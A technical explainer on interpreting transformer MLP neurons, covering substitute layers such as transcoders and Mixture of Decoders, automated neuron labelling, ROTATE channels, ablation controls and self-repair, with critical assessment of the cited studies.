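MxD(x) = a_1 W_1 z + a_2 W_2 z + … + a_N W_N z

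The vector z holds the activations of a hidden layer with the same width and kind of nonlinearity as the original's, and all of its neurons can be active. Each W_n is a sublayer, or expert, that maps z to an output. The coefficients a_n are computed from x using a separate matrix, and TopK sets all but K of them to zero.

Storing every W_n separately would be impossible in practice. A layer for Llama-3.2-3B with about 86,000 experts would need 2.16 trillion parameters. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build all the experts from one shared matrix D:

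W_n = diag(c_n) · D

Here c_n is a list of multipliers, one for each output coordinate, and diag(c_n) is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. If none of them is zero, diag(c_n) is invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank. Every expert therefore has the same rank as D, which can be as high as that of the original W_out. In trained MxDs, the experts' average rank was 99% of the maximum. The whole layer simplifies to

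MxD(x) = (a_1 c_1 + … + a_N c_N) ⊙ (D · z)

This brings the Llama layer down to 604 million parameters, the same as the transcoder it was compared with, though still about eight times as many as the original layer.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 substitute layers for four models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters. With one substitute in the model at a time, MxDs gave a lower next-token loss than transcoders at every K in the main comparison. They also gave a lower loss than skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output. The paper plots these losses without listing their values, but it reports that MxDs' normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than transcoders' at the smallest K. In a rough comparison using the paper's 16 short printed continuations from GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the text matched the original model's word for word 11 times with an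 MxD and 3 times with a transcoder.

Much of this advantage may come from keeping a dense hidden layer rather than from full rank. Oldfield and colleagues also trained a similar layer with low-rank experts. Its loss rose as the rank fell, but it still did far better than the transcoders.

That dense layer also makes an expert harder to interpret than a transcoder feature. A feature always writes in the same direction, while an expert's output depends on thousands of hidden activations and changes with every token. Labelling an expert by the text that activates it leaves most of its computation unexplained. The experts aren't very independent either, since they differ only in how they rescale the coordinates of the same vector, D · z.

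Most tests of what the experts mean measure when they are active. Single experts predicted properties such as a news article's topic about as well as transcoder features did, but were slightly worse on average at predicting properties of individual tokens, such as a person's occupation from their surname. In a steering test, MxDs and transcoders scored similarly on fluency and thematic consistency. By default, MxDs learned one expert that was active on nearly every token, so only the other K − 1 were specialised.

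### Choosing between them

| | SNMF | Transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Mixture of Decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Kept | Replaced | Replaced in every MLP layer | Replaced |
| Parts in these studies | 100–400 per layer | 24,576–98,304 per layer | 49,152 per layer | 21,490–86,015 per layer |
| What one part writes | A fixed direction | A fixed direction | A fixed direction for each layer it writes to | A direction that varies by token |

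For a single behaviour in one layer, grouping is the better starting point, and it should also take much less compute. With 100 groups, Z has about 1.4 million entries for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and there is no substitute network to train. Oldfield and colleagues needed about eight and a half hours to train one substitute layer for GPT-2 and two days for Llama-3.2-3B, each on one GPU. Grouping may be unnecessary for some behaviours, since Arora and colleagues found that some need only a few hundred single neurons.

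A few hundred groups are too few to cover everything a layer does, and SNMF hasn't been tested with thousands. Someone who wants to trace varied prompts through many layers will probably need transcoders. Single-layer transcoders are safer for checking whether the model computes an intermediate result. Cross-layer transcoders give smaller graphs, but a step missing from such a graph isn't good evidence that the model lacks it. MxDs suit a researcher who needs a close imitation of the layer and can accept parts that are harder to interpret.

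Low average loss on general text doesn't establish that a substitute is faithful on the behaviour under study. One should measure the recovery fraction on the prompts used to study that behaviour, with the fully ablated layer as the damaged model, and report how much of the effect passes through the error term. If a transcoder feature seems to matter, it also helps to find the neurons whose contributions add up to its write vector on the relevant tokens and ablate them in the original model. If that doesn't change the behaviour, the feature may exist only in the substitute, or other neurons may be able to compensate.

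## Mapping what each neuron reads and writes

Researchers who neither replace the layer nor group its neurons need to know what individual neurons do. A neuron map records, for each neuron, which inputs activate it, what it writes, and which behaviours it affects.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on varied text and sample each neuron's activations across their whole range, not only the extremes. For a gated neuron, keep separate samples for the four combinations of gate and "in" signs, and count how often each occurs.
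2. Describe the inputs. Write a label from part of each sample and check it on the rest.
3. Multiply the write vector by the unembedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged, so the list alone doesn't show which end the neuron promotes. That depends on the sign of its activation.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the write vector and each read vector, after folding the normalisation constants into the read vectors.
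5. Ablate the neuron, and record the change in a named behaviour and in the loss on general text. State the ablation baseline.
6. Write "unexplained" for any neuron, or any part of a neuron's range, that the evidence doesn't cover.

The "again" neuron from OLMo-7B's last layer, described earlier, shows what an entry might look like. Gerstner and Schütze give nearly everything it needs:

| Field | Entry |
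|---|---|
| Read vectors | Both point away from "again" |
| Write vector | Points towards "again" and a few similar tokens |
| Gate and "in" both negative | "Again" is often a plausible next word |
| Gate positive, "in" negative | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" |
| Other two combinations | Unexplained |
| Causal effect | Not reported |

On real text, this neuron's gate and "in" values have opposite signs on more than two thirds of tokens. From the weights alone, one would expect the signs to match most of the time, because the neuron's two read vectors are very similar.

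Collecting the activations takes the most computation. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on one GPU to run OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens and store the results.

The causal field is easy to misread because a neuron can matter as part of a large set and have almost no effect alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2's induction heads, the attention heads that help it continue a sequence from earlier in the text. The study used weights to rank neurons by how strongly they write into these heads, then ablated the top ones by setting them to their averages. Ablating 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the model's gain from repetition. Ablating 1,000 removed 19.5%, while random sets of the same size typically removed 0.1%. A map built by testing one neuron at a time would probably have listed all 1,000 as having no effect.

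### The key-value account

The habit of describing neurons by what they read and write comes largely from work led by Geva in 2021, which described MLP layers as key-value memories. As Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) summarise it in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, a neuron's read vector is a key that selects certain contexts, and its write vector is the value that the layer adds when the key matches. Unlike a database lookup, which returns one value, an MLP layer adds up the values of all its active neurons, each weighted by its activation. The main evidence was that the tokens a value promotes agreed with the contexts that triggered its key far more often than chance. Researchers later built model-editing methods that treat W_out as a store of associations, and others searched for "knowledge neurons" that hold particular facts.

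The account still describes a plain layer accurately, since it only renames the parts of each neuron's contribution. It fits gated neurons less well, because they have two keys and can subtract their values. It also doesn't cover how a neuron's key and value relate, even though that relationship is one of their more regular properties.

### Having a language model write the labels

A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has too many for people to label by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, extended the method to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron they did the following:

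1. They searched a large collection of chats and web pages for the text that gave the highest activations, and separately for the text that gave the most negative ones.
2. They showed 10 to 20 of these examples to a language model, with the most active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They repeated this 25 times with different examples.
3. They gave each description to a second model, the simulator, which had to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some new text. The simulator never saw the real activations of that text.
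4. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations, and kept the best.

Repeated sampling makes a large difference. In one case, five descriptions of the same neuron's positive activations scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documents. Separating positive from negative activations also helps. One neuron's most negative activations occurred on text about the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

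The final automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by human experts. The automated descriptions had an advantage because each was the best of 25 according to the same simulator that graded the comparison, while the human descriptions weren't selected this way. The automated descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

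The larger problem is that the labels may describe only a neuron's strongest activations. The new text in step 3 consisted of 20 passages with the highest activations and five random ones, so a description can score well without explaining anything in between. Suppose that in 100,000 tokens a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and 2 on 5,000 others. A label based on the strongest example covers 0.1% of the neuron's total activation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, having sometimes found that a behaviour depended on a neuron's weaker activations, which its description might not cover.

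The "again" neuron's activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, but the ones clearly related to "again" never exceed 1.58. A tool that showed only the strongest positive and negative examples would have missed them.

A neuron's strong activations can be of two kinds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots one neuron in Gemma 3 4B whose gate value is positive in all its large activations, while its "in" value is positive in about half of them and negative in the rest. The activations with positive and negative "in" values need separate labels.

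### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they detect

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies gated neurons from their weights alone. It uses two cosine similarities and counts one as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. For the gate vector, only the absolute value of the cosine matters.

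| Write vector compared with w_in | Similar or opposite to w_gate | Unrelated to w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of the direction it detects. In the conditional versions of both, the gate reads a different direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron could strengthen the direction for "review" only when the model predicts a verb. A proportional-change neuron detects "review" with its gate, then adds or subtracts it depending on the "in" value. An orthogonal-output neuron writes a different direction from any it reads.

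In all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. Enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers, and later layers tended towards depletion. They hypothesize that enrichment neurons add detail to a concept as one of the first steps in recalling a fact, but this can't be confirmed from the weights.

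They also found many neurons whose two read vectors are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. It might reduce false alarms, since another feature is less likely to overlap with both vectors than with just one.

These names describe a neuron with an open gate, meaning a positive gate value. Suppose a neuron reads and writes the same direction, and its "in" value is 2. With a gate value of 3, it adds about 5.7 times that direction. With a gate value of −1, Swish gives −0.27, so the neuron subtracts about 0.54 times the direction. An enrichment neuron with a closed gate therefore slightly weakens the direction it detects.

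Each neuron leaks only a little, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that the leaks add up. They examined ten gated models, mostly in the layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through. On a typical token, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed. Between 53% and 91% of neurons were strengthening, but they count a neuron as strengthening if its write vector agrees with w_in at all, so that share isn't comparable with counts that use the 0.5 threshold. Together, the leaks made an MLP layer write against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size. The effect varied widely between directions, and the layers amplified a fifth to a third of them.

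This changes how to interpret an earlier finding that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs. The researchers who reported it thought that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared how strongly a layer weakens the previous layer's output for the current token and for a different token. In all ten models, the weakening was at least as strong for the different token, which is hard to reconcile with selective removal.

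They also tested the cause by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.184 to 0.021, but was −0.170 after the same training with the function unchanged. The loss was 0.165 higher without the negative part, so the leaks, or something that depends on them, were useful to that model.

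Plain layers can also weaken their inputs on average. Oh and colleagues trained GELU models of up to 405 million parameters and measured whether each neuron's write vector pointed with or against what activates the neuron. At the start of training, half the neurons were opposed. In the largest models, 83.2% ended up opposed, including 98.5% of those with the strongest read-write relation. Most neurons in the gated models are strengthening instead, but gated layers can still weaken their inputs on average because a strengthening neuron with a closed gate also writes against what it reads. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no such weakening in OPT-1.3B, a plain model.

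The models learn the pairing of read and write vectors. Oh and colleagues reassigned the write vectors of trained models to different read vectors 999 times and computed the symmetry of the layer's response to small input changes. The response was more symmetric with the original pairing than with any reassignment. When they shuffled the write vectors partway through training, each one moved towards an orientation that suited its new read vector, while the read vectors stayed where they were.

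Their results also limit what we can learn from step 3 of the procedure. Few neurons had a noticeable effect on the logits, and most of those were in the last blocks. Most neurons acted through the read vectors of later layers. For such a neuron, a list of promoted tokens may look meaningful but miss its main role.

### Finding context neurons in the first layer

Searching text for high activations finds only the contexts that the text contains. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, finds some first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small almost entirely from the model's weights.

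The method relies on six first-layer attention heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on its content. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, and it divides by a sum of weights that normally changes with the text. For these heads the sum is fairly stable. Gibson measures it on one ordinary "calibration text" and then treats it as fixed. What the heads add to neuron j before its nonlinearity is then approximately

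p_1 · c_j(token 1) + p_2 · c_j(token 2) + …

Here p_i depends only on how far back a token is, and c_j(t) is the contribution of vocabulary token t to neuron j. Because c_j comes from the weights, one can compute it for every token in the vocabulary, including those absent from the calibration text.

Gibson fixes the current token as " the" and keeps neurons whose 20th-largest push exceeds a threshold. This finds hundreds of neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text. The clearest example is neuron 704, which seems to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that push it hardest in one direction include "British", "favour", "colour" and "Labour", and those in the other direction include "mom", "favor", "color" and "Texas".

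The approximations vary in accuracy. Replacing the real attention patterns with simplified ones moves about 5% of the attention to other tokens. The sums that the method treats as fixed also take unusual values on programming text, which contains few words such as "the" and "of". The method is specific to the first layer, where each attention head reads token and position vectors directly.

The nonlinearity also complicates labels taken from read weights. GELU decreases as its input rises from very negative values to about −0.75, then increases. For example, an input of −2 gives −0.05, while −1 gives −0.16. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that about 60% of the values entering GELU in its baseline model were in this decreasing region, where the token that raises a neuron's input the most produces the lowest activation. Activations in this region are all between −0.17 and 0, so the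 reversal matters little for labelling strong responses but can matter for weak ones.

### ROTATE: splitting one neuron's weights into channels

A neuron's weights apply in every context, which makes them an attractive basis for a map. But a polysemantic neuron's weights are hard to read directly because they mix several features, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) explains. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that tries to separate these features by splitting each weight vector into "vocabulary channels". ROTATE finds the channels without running the model on any text.

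The method projects a weight vector w onto the vocabulary, as in step 3 of the procedure, then measures the kurtosis of the token scores. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, in units of standard deviation. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few scores are extreme.

For example, if a vector gives ten tokens in a 10,000-token vocabulary the same positive score and every other token zero, its kurtosis is about 998. If it also gives that score to a second group of ten, its kurtosis falls to about 498. A mixture of two themes can therefore have a lower kurtosis than either theme alone. But kurtosis depends only on the scores, so ten unrelated tokens would also give 998. It can detect that a vector singles out a few tokens, but not whether those tokens are related.

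Avrahamy and colleagues checked the kurtosis signal on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as writing a single clear concept. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE then looks for a new direction v near w with a higher kurtosis. It sets v = Rw, where

R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

and adjusts h by gradient descent to minimise

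L = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens. The rest keeps v from drifting to one that is unrelated to the neuron. The "learned rotation" R is strictly a reflection, which can send w to any other vector of the same length, so learning R is a convenient way to search over directions.

After finding one channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next search has to find a different channel. It runs 50 searches for each weight vector. Together, the channels reconstruct the original vector's direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but they can lose up to 30% of its length.

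To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They compared ROTATE with SAE features that align with the same neurons' weights. In the first test, they gave a language model a channel's description and had it write 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching examples activated its neuron significantly more than the others. In the second test, they gave a language model a text that strongly activates the neuron and had it pick the right channel description out of five.

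| Model and layer | Activates the neuron: ROTATE | Best SAE | Random | Right description picked: ROTATE | Best SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

ROTATE beats the SAE features in every comparison. However, random descriptions passed the first test 17% to 25% of the time, while at a 5% significance level irrelevant descriptions should pass only about 5% of the time. Perhaps text about any specific subject activates these neurons more than neutral text does. The gap between ROTATE and the random baseline is therefore more informative than ROTATE's raw score. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were trained on the residual stream and not to split neuron weights.

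Avrahamy and colleagues then removed channels from the weights. Removing a gate channel drove the neuron's activation towards zero on the inputs that best matched that channel, and left it nearly unchanged on inputs that matched other channels. Some difference was inevitable because they had sorted the inputs by alignment with each channel, but the separation is still strong. On the write side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87% to 90% when the model decoded the write vector as text. This shows that the channels are separable parts of the vector, but not how much the model's ordinary predictions rely on them.

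The channels also gave better labels for whole neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the first 25 channels from each read vector into one description for positive activations and one for negative, and a language model compared these with Choi and colleagues' labels for 150 Llama neurons. ROTATE's descriptions did best on inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, winning 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the inputs from the Pile, a large text collection, that activated the neurons most strongly, they nearly tied with a baseline that combines top examples and vocabulary projections.

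Labels based on top examples would produce this pattern if they missed weaker activations. But activations ranked 100 to 500 aren't very weak. If the test text was about as large as the two million tokens used elsewhere in the study, rank 500 is still within the top 0.025%. The labelling also relied partly on text, because the model that described each channel was given the channel's strongest examples along with its tokens. And ROTATE can only find channels that appear in the vocabulary projection, which is a real restriction if most neurons act through later layers, as they did in Oh and colleagues' models.

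### A map of GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, maps the entire last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. He names 27 of its 3,072 neurons and sorts them into groups. He leaves the others, about 3,040 by his count, in a residual group that he doesn't claim to be able to interpret individually. By the standards of step 6, this counts in the map's favour.

Balogh presents the layer as a short program:

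1. Count how many of seven "consensus" neurons are active. Each responds to a different property of ordinary text.
2. Check whether neuron 2123 has an activation above 1. This happens on 11.3% of tokens, mostly where the next word is hard to predict, such as after a word fragment. Balogh calls these tokens exceptions.
3. On exceptions, 20 neurons (including 2123 itself) become more active. Five "core" neurons push towards very common words such as "the" and "in". Ten "differentiators" suppress wrong candidates and help complete word fragments. Five "specialists" detect boundaries between paragraphs or clauses.
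4. On every token, the residual neurons strengthen or weaken what is already in the residual stream.

The evidence for the grouping comes from which neurons are active together and from what happens when Balogh sets them to zero. The groups' outputs also add up to the layer's output almost exactly, but this doesn't support the grouping, because any way of dividing the neurons would do the same.

| Group | Neurons | Share of output size on exceptions | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
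|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | not reported | +2.1% |

The core neurons write the most but matter little on average, so contribution size would have been a poor measure of importance. Mean ablation might give smaller effects than zero ablation, since GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero.

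Balogh calls the program "diagnostic, not causal". Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so the neuron indicates an exception without activating anything. He compares it to a vote counter, whose removal wouldn't change the election. The "if" in the program therefore describes which neurons tend to be active together, rather than a step the model carries out.

Some of the co-activation evidence is also weaker than it looks. Balogh measures the overlap between two neurons as the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. On exceptions, the overlap between pairs of core neurons ranges from 0.91 to 0.998. Two unrelated neurons that were each active on 95% of those tokens would overlap by about 0.90, so the weakest pair may not be linked, although the strongest clearly is.

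The number of active consensus neurons predicts how the layer changes the probability of the correct next token. With none active, the layer raises that probability by 0.187 on average. The benefit shrinks as more become active, and when five or more are active the layer lowers the probability, by 0.020 when all seven are. Balogh concludes that the layer does harm on these tokens, which are 89% of the total, and suggests skipping it when all seven neurons are active.

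Average probability is a questionable score for this purpose, because language models are trained on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose a layer raises one correct token from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers another from 0.90 to 0.85. The average probability falls by about 0.02, the same as in Balogh's result, but the total loss on the two tokens falls by 2.2. On the tokens where all seven neurons agreed, the layer also gained more correct top predictions than it lost. Balogh leaves to future work how skipping the layer would affect perplexity.

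The map is weaker evidence about where knowledge is stored than its summary suggests. Balogh describes the knowledge as spread over the residual neurons. To look for it, he added up these neurons' contributions, from largest to smallest, on 160 factual prompts. The correct answer reached the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible answers, such as "300,000 km per" (second). For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. This fits his other claim, that the layer mainly adjusts information that attention has already brought in. If so, the residual neurons may hold few facts of their own, which would also explain why the test rarely found them. The test covered only the last MLP layer, so earlier ones could still store facts.

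Balogh also argues that such a readable program exists only in the last layer, because an automatic search found no comparable structure in the other eleven. This is weak evidence if he used the same search for every layer, because the search then also missed the structure he already knew was in the last layer. His results table gives a highest overlap of 0.123 for the automatic results in that layer, compared with 0.998 for the neurons he already knew about.

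All the experiments behind the map are Balogh's own. He found the seven consensus neurons in an earlier paper and recovered the same seven here with the same criteria on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which tests consistency but isn't an independent check. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) mentions his reading of MLP neurons as binary routers as related work but doesn't test it. For now, the program is best treated as one researcher's hypothesis. It should be easy to check, because the model is small and Balogh has released his code and data. He also predicts that GPT-2 Medium and Large have a similar structure in their last layers, which others can test.

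## Testing a neuron map and finding what it hides

It's easy to give a neuron in the map a plausible but wrong label. Four tests, run in this order, catch most of these errors. The ablation tests require a set of neurons that share a label, such as "addition", and a behaviour that matches the label.

| Test | Failure | What the failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Use the label to predict activations on new text | The predictions are poor | The label is wrong, or it covers only the strongest activations |
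| Ablate the neurons, then compare the named behaviour with others | Nothing changes | The model doesn't use the information in these neurons, or other parts compensate |
| | Everything gets worse | The neurons do general work, or the ablation is too crude |
| Keep the neurons and ablate the others | The behaviour disappears | The map leaves out neurons that the behaviour needs |
| Ablate matched random neurons | They do as much harm | The harm comes from the size of the disturbance, whichever neurons one picks |

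The new text in the prediction test should include near misses. If a neuron responds only to "red", the label "colours" will fit all its strong activations, and only a sentence about another colour, such as blue, will reveal the error.

Passing the third test doesn't show that the neurons work alone in the intact model. GPT-J's addition neurons passed it, and so did the six subcomponents that predicted "her". But those six failed once other subcomponents were partly switched back on.

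### What to match

A random control set should at a minimum have the same number of neurons in each layer as the tested set. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, draws 20 such random sets for each tested set. For the eight tested sets with the largest effects, it draws 20 more that also match on how often the neurons are active and on their average gate value. The extra matching matters because selection methods often favour active neurons, and switching those off disturbs the model more than switching off less active ones.

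The same study warns that in tasks with only two possible answers, almost any set of neurons that affects the decision will look specific to one of them, because anything that lowers the probability of one answer raises that of the other. Showing specificity requires a comparison from outside the task.

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) combines several comparisons into a test that passes only if all of them hold. It uses SAE features, but the design would work for neurons. Ablating features that seem to signal an ungrammatical sentence should make ungrammatical sentences more likely, and do so more than ablating equally many random features. The effect on well-formed sentences should be small and not significantly different from the effect of the random ablation. The limit on size matters because a significance test on too few sentences can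 miss a real difference. The gap between the effects on ungrammatical and well-formed sentences should also be larger than with random features.

In their study of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues never tested a set of neurons on the task used to select it, since an effect there would be trivial.

### Specific neurons that rarely recur

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the ablation tests to six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every MLP neuron by attribution and kept the top 10%. The task's set consisted of the neurons that made the cut on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed this set, measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and compared it with accuracy after zeroing a random set of the same size:

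necessity = (accuracy without random set − accuracy without task set) / intact accuracy

If the intact model scores 80%, and the two ablated models score 72% and 32%, the necessity is 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for four of the six tasks. Zeroing the set left accuracy unchanged on the task of naming the right person in sentences about John and Mary.

Li and Subramani measured specificity as the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own set minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' sets. The gap was 29.4 percentage points when they selected neurons by integrated gradients and 26.8 points with RelP. For sets of attention heads and whole MLP layers, it was only 0.7 and 5.4 points respectively, so removing another task's components did nearly as much damage. A map of neurons can therefore separate tasks that a list of important layers can't. They used zero ablation, but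 mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

The neurons in a task's set made up only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers. Each example's top 10% contains 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so 4% is still around 900 to 1,400. Random selections would almost never agree this often, so these tasks do have a common core. But most neurons that attribution selects on one example don't recur on others. Some may be noise, since a top 10% will include neurons with tiny scores, though reuse was also low when Li and Subramani kept fewer neurons.

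A label such as "addition neuron" may therefore be accurate but leave out most of what the model uses for a particular sum. Which neurons are selected also depends heavily on the attribution method. Of the neurons that either method selected for a task, only 16% were selected by both.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a much cleaner result in a transformer trained on number puzzles. Some last-layer neurons seemed to respond when only one digit could go in a particular cell. The researchers collected 1,000 boards with two such cells and set the neurons for one cell to their average values. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 for that cell and rose by 0.66 for the other. The second cell is a strong control because general damage to the model would have affected both cells. Logits are the right measure here because a drop in the probability of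 filling one cell must raise the probability of filling the other, even if the model evaluates the other cell exactly as before. However, a puzzle with fixed rules and cells is an easy case, and labels for text are rarely so exact.

### An early map that failed

An informal project from 2022 illustrates a failure of specificity. A researcher traced how individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL affected factual predictions, linked the neurons to the tokens they influenced, and grouped neurons with similar links. The resulting clusters were associated with topics.

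The researcher then impaired one cluster at a time, about 2–3% of the units in every layer, and measured how well the model predicted keywords on several topics. One test impaired the "athlete" cluster and used 800 prompts each about athletes, artists and companies. Another impaired a "toxic comments" cluster. Performance fell smoothly as the impairment grew stronger, but it fell about equally on every topic.

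The result held for random noise, for noise that was always negative, and for scaling the values down, so the type of impairment probably doesn't explain it. The clusters may have consisted of neurons that matter for many predictions. The intervention may also have missed the intended neurons, because it acted on the layer's output just before it joined the residual stream, when the contributions of all the neurons were already mixed. Impairing random sets of the same size would have shown whether the clusters differed from random ones. The project was small and nobody had reviewed its code, but it's a useful warning that tidy clusters are no evidence of separate functions.

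### Encoded information and used information

A model can carry information it doesn't use. Researchers often look for information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a verb's tense, from a model's internal values. They then rank neurons by how much each one helps the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, describe two problems with this approach.

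A probe's accuracy depends on both the quality of the neuron ranking and the quality of the probe. In some tests, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen neurons than another did with its own top-ranked neurons. The more accurate probe was also better at memorising which words had which label, which isn't evidence about the neurons.

A probe that performs well shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in multilingual BERT and checked the predicted words. A successful change should alter only the property in question. If that property is tense, for example, "makes" should become "made" but not "prepared".

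In most cases, zeroing 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer caused no additional errors. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. Shifting each neuron's value towards its average for the other label was more effective at switching predictions to that label. With 50 neurons selected for Spanish gender, this changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions had the right word with the wrong gender. When 50 neurons from the same ranking were zeroed instead, these figures were 1% and 0%.

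The simplest ranking, which compares each neuron's average value between labels, worked best for these changes. It usually did worse than the others when used to select neurons for probes. Encoded and used information overlap, but a ranking for one can therefore be a poor guide to the other.

The "neurons" in this study are entries of a layer's output vector, so the counts don't carry over to hidden MLP units. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference between the two averages for the top-ranked neuron. They show that the model responds to large changes in these neurons, but they are weaker evidence that it relies on them at their ordinary values. Even so, the distinction between encoding and use applies directly to a neuron map. Predicting activations from a label tests what a neuron encodes, but testing whether the rest of the model uses that neuron requires an intervention.

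### Self-repair

An ablation can also fail to reveal a component that the model does use, because later parts of the model may make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

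Researchers first saw this compensation on narrow tasks, where "backup" heads took over after the main heads were removed. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text by replacing the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. On average, the models partly compensated for many of the heads replaced in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

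They expected later heads and MLP layers to explain all of this. But even heads with nothing after them except the final normalisation showed some repair. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, so the divisor in that step falls from S to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, measured from the average logit, and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If removing the head raises S/S′ to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has compensated for the removal.

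The baseline affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale changed in this direction on 91% of those tokens when they used values from other text, 99% when they used the average, and 100% when they used zero.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They rightly treat this as a rough indication. Limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100% removes negative values, which can push the average up. The paper elsewhere describes the figure as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If 60% of a head's direct effect is repaired, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair. The results show that normalisation matters, but the exact size of its contribution remains uncertain.

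### Erasure neurons

Some MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is the head's total effect, and again no backup takes over. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

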